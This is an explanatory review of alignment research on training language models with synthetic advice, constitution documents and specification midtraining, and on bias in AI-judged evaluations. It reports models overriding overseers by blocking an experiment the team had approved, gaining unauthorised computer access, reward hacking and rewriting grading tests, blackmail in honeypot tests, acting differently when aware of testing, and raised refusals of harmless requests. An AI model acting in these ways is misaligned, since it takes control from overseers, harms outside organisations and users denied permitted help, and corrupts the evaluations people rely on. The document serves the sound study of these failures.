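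They suspect that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned from its original training text, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI. It may treat the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continue it as such stories usually go. In one sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This suggests that safety training had tied good behaviour partly to the Claude character, though it doesn't show that science fiction caused the bad behaviour.

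Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Both had finished their original training before Anthropic published the blackmail test, so their original training data could not have included descriptions of it.

### Training on scenarios like the test

The researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a rival system. They let the model respond, used an AI judge to discard responses in which the model misbehaved, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the rest. Although every example showed an AI resisting a temptation much like the ones in the tests, average misbehaviour on the three tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

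One likely reason is that the examples taught the model little that it didn't already do. Sonnet 4 had resisted in 78% of test runs before this training, and discarding its failures left only its ordinary successes. This was close to what Kulynych and colleagues call bootstrapping.

Choosing responses by their scores from Anthropic's preference model worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues believe that this model, like Claude, was poor at judging how an AI should behave in these situations.

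The researchers then added a paragraph of instructions when generating the model's responses and removed it before training, so that the model would learn to respond as instructed without seeing the paragraph. The most effective paragraph described an AI that is open about its uncertainty, opposes deception, argues against rules it finds unjust and leaves final decisions to people.

The AI resisted temptation with or without these instructions, but it explained itself differently. In one response without them, an AI that assesses damage to fishing boats refused to sabotage a competitor, after a long discussion of its repair goals and the competitor's safety record. In a response with them, an AI facing an unfair performance comparison said that altering the figures would falsify records, and planned to challenge the comparison through proper channels. (These were explanations in the visible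 answer. The researchers had turned off the model's separate reasoning.)

Training on these fuller responses reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. Enlarging the dataset from about 30 million tokens to about 85 million reduced it to about 1%. Some datasets differed in size, but the researchers repeated part of the comparison with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each and got similar results.

### Advice for people with dilemmas

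In the data that looked different from the tests, a user has the dilemma, and the AI only gives advice and has nothing to gain or lose. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around some form of oversight.

Kutasov and colleagues print one conversation picked at random. A security architect for a power grid explains that staff must approve any automated defence that could affect more than 10% of the network. Attackers are exploiting the delay, and the architect asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to name a number, because the decision belongs to people who know the grid and are accountable for it. It suggests letting the software take small, reversible steps by itself while people approve the larger ones, and it asks whether the approval process could be faster.

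Three million tokens of such advice did as well on the honeypot tests as 85 million tokens of test-like data.

| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Approximate size | Misbehaviour, average of three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, failures removed | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, fuller ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
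| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, in which an AI system tests a model in many situations. The comparison included models trained on the smaller and larger sets of test-like data.

This is good evidence that training data doesn't have to resemble a test to improve the result. It is weaker evidence that being unlike the test made the data better, because the two kinds of data also differed in quality. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice using the relevant part of the constitution, while the test-like responses were generated with a paragraph of added instructions. Nobody reports rewriting the test-like responses in the same way, which would show how much of the advantage came from the advice format.

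### The six steps and what happened without them

The advice came from a pipeline with six steps:

1. Divide the constitution into smaller sections.
2. Invent situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated work.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message and any background instructions.
4. Have Claude review the draft and make it more realistic.
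5. Generate an answer, with added instructions to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude review the whole conversation next to the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the answer to fit it better.

The fourth step dealt with habits that made the messages recognisably artificial. The invented users tended to introduce themselves by name, explain far more than a real person would, and write in tidy paragraphs. Misbehaviour was 2% without this step and 1% with it, which is too close to count as a difference. Realism therefore seems to have mattered little on these tests. Similarly, generated skin photographs helped Google's classifier even though dermatologists couldn't use half of a sample of them.

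Without the final rewrite, training reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 19%, even though the model that wrote the answers had been instructed to follow the constitution. Most of the improvement from the full process therefore depended on reviewing and revising each answer, and the advice format alone can't explain it.

The researchers used Sonnet 4 itself for this work because the more capable Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour they wanted to remove. Sonnet 4 had misbehaved in more than a fifth of test runs, and training on the data it produced nearly eliminated the misbehaviour. This is possible if a model can recognise a good answer more reliably than it acts well under pressure, especially when it has a written standard to consult. Bai and colleagues relied on the same difference in 2022, when they had their assistant criticise and revise its own replies. Kutasov and colleagues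 expect that newer models could combine the drafting and rewriting steps.

### How Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the test

According to Kutasov and colleagues, the test-like data reduced misbehaviour on the honeypot tests but not on the broader assessment, which was a more serious drawback than its size. They consider such training risky because it lowers the measured rate of misbehaviour without much general improvement, making the remaining problems harder to detect.

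Anthropic trained one released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the synthetic honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training data, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models, which were not trained on such honeypots. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the honeypots, but it does show that Sonnet 4.5's near-perfect blackmail score was a poor guide to the rest of its behaviour.

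Anthropic also reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the agentic misalignment evaluation, which includes the blackmail scenario. Haiku 4.5 is the only other released model that Anthropic trained on the synthetic honeypots, so the run of perfect scores began with a model trained on scenarios similar to the test. Anthropic published the blackmail scenario in 2025, so later models may have been helped by descriptions of it in their training text.

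Kutasov and colleagues think that if a model is vulnerable to one particular trick, it is sensible to train on that trick. They treated blackmail differently because they saw it as a symptom of a wider failure.

The advice data wasn't entirely independent of the tests either. At the start of the pipeline, the researchers gave Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a willingness to take extreme action for its own interests, and asked for relevant principles from the constitution. They also used the honeypot tests to compare many versions of their datasets. The final 1% is therefore partly the result of selection, as when Google used outside test data to help choose a filter for its skin images. The broader assessment is better evidence because it covered situations the advice data wasn't designed for.

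### Documents and stories about a well-behaved AI

The researchers thought the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning, and they tried to teach the constitution more generally through synthetic document training. This is further training on generated articles, stories and other texts instead of conversations. They applied it to a base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, and then fine-tuned the model on ordinary conversations.

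To vary the documents, Anthropic had Claude list about a hundred types and split them into several thousand narrower ones, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress. Claude wrote several documents of each kind, and a new instance of Claude edited each one. A final step scored the documents for consistency with the constitution and removed the worst. Some documents were meant to criticise the constitution, but none could quote Claude behaving badly, in case the model learned that Claude behaves this way.

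Kutasov and colleagues also turned documents into conversations in which Claude gives the same information in answer to a user's questions about its values. Models trained on the original documents recalled the constitution better and fabricated less about it than models trained on the conversations, though the difference was smaller on open-ended questions. The researchers suggest that models already learn facts from documents, whereas chats full of unfamiliar claims might teach a model that the assistant makes things up.

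Training on more than 300 million tokens of such text, including some fiction, cut the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. With more emphasis on stories about admirable AI characters, the rate fell from 65% to 19%. The starting rates are higher than the 22% for Sonnet 4 because they cover blackmail alone and come from models with much less safety training. Because of these differences, the results can't be used to judge whether documents work better or worse than advice.

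In an early experiment, the researchers had a base model continue a prompt that introduced a story about a superintelligent AI that follows the constitution. Later, they generated about 12,000 stories that also described a character's thoughts and feelings, and showed it setting boundaries, handling self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations. Although the stories were not about blackmail, adding them to the other documents reduced blackmail and other honeypot failures by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological detail mattered, since any stories about kind AI characters might have worked as well.

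This is the most encouraging result for a gap that nobody has noticed, because the documents and stories reduced blackmail even though they started from the constitution as a whole. The advice pipeline started from a description of the failure. However, the documents and stories only reduced blackmail to 19%, and they took 300 million tokens, a hundred times as much text as the advice dataset.

Models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had absorbed its content to some extent rather than just memorising the words. But the models were trained on different amounts of text, and more text could have improved both results separately. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. Even Opus 4.5 showed this difference, which suggests that a model can learn how Claude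 should behave without fully taking on the role.

In *Constitutional adapters* (2026), Lowet, a fellow in an Anthropic programme, and Kurzeja, who is independent, used Claude Opus 5 to generate about 18,000 pieces of advice and stories from Claude's constitution. As a useful control, they generated a second set in almost the same way from a handbook on careful work that contained no ethical values. They then trained small add-ons for open models of up to 8 billion parameters.

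The add-ons trained on the constitution made the models better at resisting attempts to trick them into giving harmful answers, while those trained on the handbook made them worse, so the improvement came from the constitution's content rather than from Claude's writing in general. In tests with simulated email, the constitution add-ons almost eliminated leaks of embarrassing information. The strongest versions, which subtracted the effect of the handbook, also raised the models' refusal rate on harmless requests by roughly 10 to 18 percentage points. Claude models wrote the training data and graded most of these results, so some shared errors could have gone unnoticed.

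### Does the effect survive reinforcement learning?

Developers usually finish training with reinforcement learning, which could erase what a model learned from documents. To test this, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One trained only on general conversations and tool use. The other three trained first on constitutional documents, then each on a different dataset: the same general data, good answers to harmful requests, or answers about the model's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

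The versions that started out better aligned stayed ahead through reinforcement learning on the honeypot tests, questions about the constitution and a light version of the automated assessment. Reinforcement learning added to the earlier improvement, although it improved models' recall of the constitution without raising their scores on open-ended questions about values.

The researchers also found a simple way to widen the coverage of reinforcement learning. They took existing chats with harmful requests, left the user's message unchanged, and added longer background instructions and descriptions of tools that were useless for the task. Mixing in these versions produced a small but significant improvement on the honeypot tests, so part of the original gap may have come from superficial features of the training chats.

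All of this reinforcement learning rewarded good behaviour. In practice, a badly designed task can encourage reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the grading to get a high score. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to reduce that risk.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested what happens when rewards contradict a constitution. Roger works at Anthropic, but they used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, which they trained on documents, example answers and rewards based on a short constitution. This training made the model refuse harmful requests more reliably but did not lower its rate of harmful actions on the agentic misalignment tests. Two of the three trained versions did somewhat worse on those tests than the original model.

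They then rewarded harmful answers to requests written in a particular format. Halfway through, the constitution-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests and the original model to 82%. By the end, the rates were about the same. The constitution-trained models wrote arguments that their rules did not apply before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model. In a separate experiment with coding tasks that rewarded cheating, the constitution didn't prevent the models from learning to cheat.

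Giving reasons for the constitution's rules also made little difference. That seems to contradict the main lesson of Anthropic's experiments, but the test was weak. The only version with substantive reasons justified honesty and avoiding harm by appealing to America's interests, and one of its five rules was a preference for certain cheeses. A constitution with better reasons might hold up better.

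Consistent with Khursheed and colleagues, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that synthetic document training does not protect a model from the broader misalignment that can follow when it learns to reward hack. The persistence that Kutasov and colleagues found therefore applies to rewards that agree with the constitution, and there is no good reason to assume it holds for rewards that conflict with the constitution.

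### What people supplied and what Claude supplied

People at Anthropic supplied the constitution, the description of the failure and the instructions for each step. The 19% result without the final rewrite shows that applying this outside information carefully made a large difference. Claude models supplied nearly everything else, including the situations, users, answers and revisions, so a misunderstanding of the constitution could have passed through every step. Kutasov and colleagues don't report a systematic human review of the final answers.

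The honeypot scenarios used as checks were also artificial, and the broader assessment covers a finite list of problems. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that Claude might take harmful actions in situations their tests don't include, and that a score of 0% doesn't guarantee safety. They can't fully explain why documents work better than chats. They also warn that other companies may get different results with different models and training methods.

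### Claude models since then

Anthropic has applied these techniques to every released model since Opus 4.5, alongside many other changes. Its reports on later models therefore can't show what the generated data contributed, but they show which problems remain.

Anthropic's own tests showed fairly good results up to the summer of 2026. In February, the company reported that Opus 4.6 had a rate of misaligned behaviour about as low as Opus 4.5's. In June, it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 followed the constitution better than Sonnet 4.6 and took fewer risky actions on its own initiative. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, lists no new concerning alignment properties.

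Newer tests have found other kinds of misbehaviour. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models in a fictional AI laboratory where the team had overruled the model's ethical objection to an experiment. They ran five Claude models, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8, for 100 runs in total. In 39 runs, the model blocked or changed the experiment without permission and told the team. Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of its 20 runs, Opus 4.8 in 5 and Opus 4.7 in 2. None of the five models secretly sabotaged the experiment in any run.

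These models were open about what they did, which is much better than sabotage or blackmail, but they still overrode the people in charge. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates, because they developed the scenario partly by testing it on Opus 4.5. With only 20 runs per model, a model that scored zero could still have a true rate of secret sabotage as high as 16%.

The most worrying evidence is in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had mistakenly connected them to the internet. One case involved an early version of Opus 4.6. After the fourth case came to light, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts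 and found no other cases as serious.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, acknowledges that the company's internal alignment tests missed these incidents. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low". Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5 on the company's automated assessment. Anthropic says that, unless marked otherwise, its alignment tests don't share prompts or detailed scenarios with its training, which should reduce the problem that Sonnet 4.5 illustrated.

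Anthropic also found a case of the conflicting rewards that Kutasov and colleagues had set aside. Some training tasks showed Mythos 5.1 a login screen without giving it a password, and rewarded it for guessing one. In a separate test Anthropic built for this behavior, every Claude model tested tried to guess or find login details in every run, and Mythos 5.1 took more extreme measures in about 20% of runs. About half of the training environments for computer use either encouraged some form of cheating or left room for it. Anthropic removed these environments from future training until it could fix them.

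Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.2, in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), his review of the company's report on the model, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is still low. In 43% of the transcripts from Mythos 5.2's automated assessment, Anthropic found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice, up from 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) says the company doesn't estimate how much this changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the behaviour look better or worse.

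## Training on documents about a model specification

Developers can't write an example for every situation a model will meet, so much of its behaviour depends on how it extends the examples it has. Model spec midtraining is an attempt to control how it does this. A language model turns the developer's specification into articles, reports and other documents, and the new model trains on them before it trains on any examples of good behaviour. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method, in work at Anthropic and its fellowship programme. It is a form of synthetic document training, like Anthropic's work with constitution documents and stories. The documents can change what a model learns from its examples, but the effect is fragile, and documents can spread bad behaviour as well as good.

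### From a specification to documents

After a model's original training, or pretraining, the method adds a stage of training on documents that discuss the specification and the reasons behind it. Fine-tuning then uses conversations that show an assistant acting on the specification.

Developers generate the documents much as Anthropic generated its constitution documents. For example, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) combined 36 settings with 68 document types, such as incident reports, press releases and oral histories, and assigned each document one part of the rules. A judge model then checked the documents against the original rules.

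### Two sets of values from the same examples

Suppose a model's training conversations express a preference for cream cheese over Brie. The model could learn to prefer affordable things, American things, or only cream cheese, because all three preferences fit the examples.

Li and colleagues wrote two specifications with the same cheese preferences, one justifying them by affordability and the other by pro-American values. For each specification, they trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on documents about it, then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained only on the documents showed the intended values less strongly.

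Baines and colleagues tried to reproduce this on six models. They wanted to know whether documents and examples together do more than the sum of their separate effects. If $T$ is how strongly a model shows a value, the test is whether

$$T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{examples only}} - T_{\text{documents only}} + T_{\text{neither}} > 0.$$

Baines and colleagues tested two values in six models, which gave twelve comparisons. Six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five could not be distinguished from zero. In three of the models, the documents about America had a stronger effect without the cheese conversations than with them. So the documents often shift a model's values, but not always by changing what it learns from the conversations. Baines and colleagues trained each version only once, whereas Li and colleagues averaged over four training runs.

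### Less misbehaviour in email tests

Li and colleagues also used the agentic misalignment tests, a family of email scenarios that includes the blackmail test. Their fine-tuning data contained only short conversations, without tools or hidden temptations. The table shows how often models misbehaved.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
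| Documents, then the same kind of conversations | 5% | 7% |

Baines and colleagues retested the released models and measured 3% for Qwen2.5 and 11% for Qwen3 in the last row. Their figures for conversations alone nearly matched the original ones, so adding the documents had a very large benefit on one model and a benefit of only about 3 percentage points on the other.

The documents helped most when there were few conversations to train on. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. On Qwen2.5, training with documents needed about one-fortieth as many conversations to reach a similar result. On Qwen3, training on conversations with written reasoning matched training with documents by 80,000 conversations, when both methods brought misbehaviour close to zero.

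The specification was written with this kind of failure in mind. It explained how fear of termination can distort a model's judgment, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training on documents can help a model apply a known principle in a new setting, but it doesn't show that such training helps with a failure the developers haven't foreseen.

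### Which specifications worked better

To find out what a specification should contain, Li and colleagues wrote three versions with the same five core rules. The first had only the rules, the second added the reasons for them, and the third instead added more detailed subrules until it was as long as the second. They used the same amount of training data for each.

Adding either subrules or reasons to the bare rules reduced misbehaviour. Reasons worked better than subrules against what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its rules to justify a harmful action. On Qwen2.5, policy misuse fell from 20% with bare rules to 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. On Qwen3, it fell from 6% to 2% with subrules and 0% with reasons. This supports explaining rules to models. However, Khursheed and colleagues found that reasons helped little once later training rewarded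 breaking the rules, though the reasons they tested were weak.

### Documents that taught reward hacking

An earlier Anthropic experiment shows that training on documents can also teach a model bad behavior. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two large sets of documents, one describing a fictional world where Claude always reward hacks and the other a world where it never does. The documents discussed reward hacking but contained no demonstrations of it.

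The researchers trained models on one of the two sets, then gave them tasks likely to elicit cheating, such as writing a favourable product review from a specification sheet. The table shows the share of responses from the two most capable models that a classifier labelled as reward hacking.

| Model | No added documents | "Never hacks" documents | "Always hacks" documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, from an internal series | 4.7% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
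| Claude Haiku base model | 4.1% | 2.9% | 7.2% |

The pattern was less consistent in the smaller models, and some of the classifier's criteria were vague enough that an innocent response could count. But the "always hacks" documents also made Haiku more deceptive and more likely to flatter users' political views, and it very occasionally rewrote the tests that graded its code.

Even the documents meant to encourage good behaviour had a side effect. After training on them, the XL model reasoned about how to get reward in 2.2% of responses, up from 0.5%. Hu and colleagues attribute the increase to documents with the argument that following the user's intent is the most efficient way to maximise reward.

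Realistic assistant training afterwards removed most of the harm, including the rewriting of tests, though some smaller effects remained. In a further experiment, all the models rarely reasoned about reward after fine-tuning. The researchers then trained them in an environment where cheating earned reward, and such reasoning became much more common in the models that had trained on the "always hacks" documents, a difference that a test right after fine-tuning would have missed.

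### When the examples leave out a rule

Baines and colleagues tested more directly what happens when a rule appears in the documents but not in the examples. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships under a charter, and trained models on 190 million tokens of text about it. Seven clauses of the charter could decide who got a job, and the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of them.

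Models followed the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, with or without the documents. For the other two clauses, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters) and from 26% to 37% in the smaller Gemma 3 27B. The gains shrank when the researchers used general descriptions in place of documents with worked cases for those two clauses, so part of the benefit evidently came from the examples.

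Fine-tuning made the omission worse in a second invented setting, a programming language called Python 4. After training on documents about the language, GLM-4.5-Air used four of its unusual rules in 75% of the problems designed to test them. The figure fell to 50% after the researchers fine-tuned the model on 1,024 examples, nearly all of them programs that used four other rules. In the smallest model, it fell from 48% to 9%. The models may have learned that correct Python 4 looks like the examples and excludes anything missing from them.

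A few contrary examples did even more damage. When every fine-tuning example was consistent with both the charter and the pursuit of profit, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter in 90% of later conflicts between the two. Replacing 2% of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%. Li and colleagues' method withstood contrary examples better in the email tests, but still not well. With 2% of the answers changed to break the specification, Qwen2.5's rate of misbehaviour rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% for a model trained without the documents.

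OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, is also discouraging. OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that behaved well, and another on documents about AIs that behaved badly. After reasoning training, the two differed as expected on questions close to the documents. On tests where they acted as agents, both scored about the same on average as a model trained on neither set. These documents were not about a specification, though, and no safety training followed, so the experiment doesn't test Li and colleagues' full method.

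### Gaps in the specification itself

In the charter experiment, the specification at least contained the missing rules. If a specification leaves something out, the model that writes the documents has to either fill the gap or leave the same gap in the documents.

Suppose a specification tells an assistant to be honest with users but doesn't mention other AI agents. Most of the generated documents will probably leave them out too. When a story does include another agent, whether the writing model applies the rule to it will depend on that model's own training. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises the same concern about vague principles such as doing what is "good for humanity", which a model interprets using its training data in ways that are hard to detect before release. Thousands of documents could teach the writing model's interpretation, which may be sensible but which nobody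 at the company chose.

The documents are more likely to repeat a mistake in the specification than correct it, because developers check them against the specification. Baines and colleagues' judge rejected any document that misstated the charter or decided a case by a factor the charter didn't include. That made sense in an invented world with complete rules. With a real specification, the same check would reject a document that corrected a bad rule or added a consideration the developers had forgotten. The specification is the main outside information here, as the causal graph was for Ibrahim and colleagues' X-rays, and generating more documents from it can't show that it is wrong.

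A mistaken reason could affect more of a model's behavior than a mistaken rule. In the cheese experiment, Li and colleagues deliberately changed a model's political opinions by attaching a reason to a food preference. A developer who had added that reason carelessly and tested only the cheese preferences would have seen a perfect result and missed the political change.

No published experiment seems to have tested directly what happens when a specification omits a principle. Khursheed and colleagues came closest when they left the rule against causing harm out of the constitution in one version of their experiment with rewards for harmful answers. The model was about as slow to learn the harmful behaviour as models trained with the rule, so something other than the rule slowed them down. But OpenAI had already trained the original model to refuse openly harmful requests, so the omission left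 little for the documents to fill. A better test would remove a principle the model couldn't have learned elsewhere, such as a clause of the invented charter, and see whether the model could work out the missing clause from the charter's purpose. The nearest evidence on mistakes in a specification comes from the reward-hacking documents, which suggest that models do absorb mistakes.

### Who would notice

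Tests written from the specification won't reveal what it lacks. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, describes a test with 678 questions covering all 35 articles of a constitution. A model can get full marks without facing any situation that the constitution's writers forgot, and if an article is mistaken, the model earns marks for following it.

Asking a model about its rules also isn't enough to tell whether it will follow them. The charter-trained model that mostly chose profit after the 2% change could still answer questions about the charter correctly, and it endorsed the charter about as often as the model that followed it.

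Comparing different models is more promising. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values, and compared how twelve models from four companies answered. They also had AI judges check five OpenAI models against the company's specification. Where those models disagreed most, all five failed the check in 9.7% of cases, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. Many of these failures came from contradictions or unclear wording in the specification. The judges often disagreed about what it required.

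This method finds gaps that models fill differently. If the models all make the same wrong assumption, they will agree and the method will miss the gap. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends using models from different companies. It also applies the comparison to real users' conversations, which can include problems that neither the people who wrote the specification nor a model inventing test questions would think of. People then review the proposed corrections.

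### OpenAI's revised specification

These questions matter more as developers rely less on detailed rules. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. It is exploring training methods meant to teach models why the principles matter. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI also dropped most of its style rules and admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new text.

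Li and colleagues' results give some support to teaching reasons, but the choice of examples will matter too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new examples, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. If he is right, training on documents that repeat those examples would leave the same problem as the cheese conversations, because a model could give every expected answer without learning which value should take priority when two conflict.

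## Overstated confidence in alignment evaluations

Developers often use language models to write the scenarios for an alignment test, play the users and grade the answers. If similar models also generated the training data, the test may omit the same situations as that data, and the grader may accept mistakes that the tested model learned from it. Rehman and colleagues' X-ray classifiers similarly scored best on images from the generator that had supplied their training data.

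### What a thousand clean results show

Suppose a developer generates 1,000 scenarios and the model misbehaves in none of them. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.3%. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.3%.

That bound covers only the kinds of situation that the generator writes. Suppose they make up 80% of what the model meets in deployment, and the other 20% are, for example, long tasks shared with other AI agents. The test says nothing about that 20%, where the failure rate could in principle be anything up to 100%. The bound for deployment as a whole is

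$$0.8 \times 0.3\% + 0.2 \times 100\% \approx 20.2\%.$$

With 10,000 scenarios from the same generator, the 0.3% falls to 0.03%, but the overall bound only falls to 20.02%. If the developer instead drew 100 cases at random from deployment and found no failures, the overall bound would be about 3%, which is tighter than any number of generated scenarios could give.

The 20.2% is an upper limit rather than an estimate, because the model may behave just as well in the untested situations. The developer may have good reasons to expect that, but they would have to come from evidence other than the 1,000 scenarios.

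The 0.3% bound may be too low even for the situations the test covers. If the 1,000 scenarios are variations on 50 basic situations, and the model behaves the same way in every variation, the test amounts to 50 trials and the bound is 5.8%. If the grader misses half of all failures, the 0.3% bound doubles to 0.6%. If the grader always accepts one kind of failure, no number of clean results can rule that kind out.

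### Judges that favour related models

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI judges overrate models that learned from a model related to the judge. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small student model on each set of answers. The three teacher models then judged the students against each other on two public sets of questions.

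The leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate with both teachers. If two students were equally good, a score of 23.6% would mean that each won 62% of comparisons when its own teacher judged and 38% when the other teacher did. The table gives the scores for students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
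|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, similar generation | 8.9% |
| Same family, older generation | 2.8% |

The effect was close to zero when the teachers were GPT-4o and Llama. It also fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the students learned from the teachers' preference labels instead of imitating their answers.

The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier distinguished the three students with 82.4% accuracy, so the students had evidently picked up distinctive habits. In a later version of the test, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%.

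These scores compare judges with each other, so they don't show which judge was closer to human opinion. On human-labelled comparisons, GPT-4's errors favoured models trained on its outputs by a margin of 17.8 percentage points. Changing the judge's instructions didn't help. Adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced the margin to 7.3 points.

Those models are all old now, but newer ones also favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from four developers answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without being told which model wrote each. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges ranked it. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

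Comparing the ranks that different judges give the same answer separates favouritism from quality. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competition, but this figure overstates its bias because the judges as a group also put it first in 69.3% of rankings. When ranks for the same answer were compared, its bias was 0.97 places.

Hiding the authors' names does little to reduce favouritism. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names, favouritism fell slightly, by 0.09 places. This limits what Anthropic's own check can show. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic tested whether its models gave a transcript a higher score when told that Claude had written it. For its strongest models, the difference was less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. That is reassuring about bias from the label, but a judge could still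 favour Claude's style or share its mistaken beliefs.

Ansari and colleagues can't yet say how often a judge approved its own medical errors, because their physicians haven't finished reviewing the answers. In some cases the judge may have been right and the other seven wrong.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied favouritism within model families by ensuring that no judge saw its own answers. Across four families of older open models, answers won 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the others. The effect remained after they adjusted for human judgments of quality. Judges also found text from their own family easier to predict, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

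The evidence that models prefer their own text is mixed. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five older models chose between descriptions written by people and by models. It found no detectable preference for a model's own text (an estimated 1.9 percentage points, with a range from −0.8 to 4.6). But all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Using judges from several companies can reduce favouritism towards one model family, but it won't correct a preference that all the judges share.

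How much judge bias matters depends on how the score is used. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found that judges were modestly more lenient towards models from their own family, but correcting for this left the ranking much the same. A bias of that size could still change which of two close competitors scores higher, or make an unacceptable failure rate look acceptable.

### Scores that rise on worthless labels

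A score can also improve when the judge has learned nothing useful. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) randomly swapped some of the "better" and "worse" labels in a public dataset of human preferences, then trained preference models on the altered data. When half the labels are swapped, the labels contain no more information than coin flips.

Another language model then wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each preference model selected the answer it scored highest. Wu graded these selections with a preference model trained on the original labels. The selections of the model trained with half the labels swapped were no better than random, yet the scores it gave them rose steadily as it chose from more answers.

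That rise was bound to happen, because the highest of 64 random numbers is usually higher than the highest of eight. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 64 will average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean even if the scores don't measure anything. A developer who picks answers or model versions by their score therefore needs a different test to find out whether they improved.

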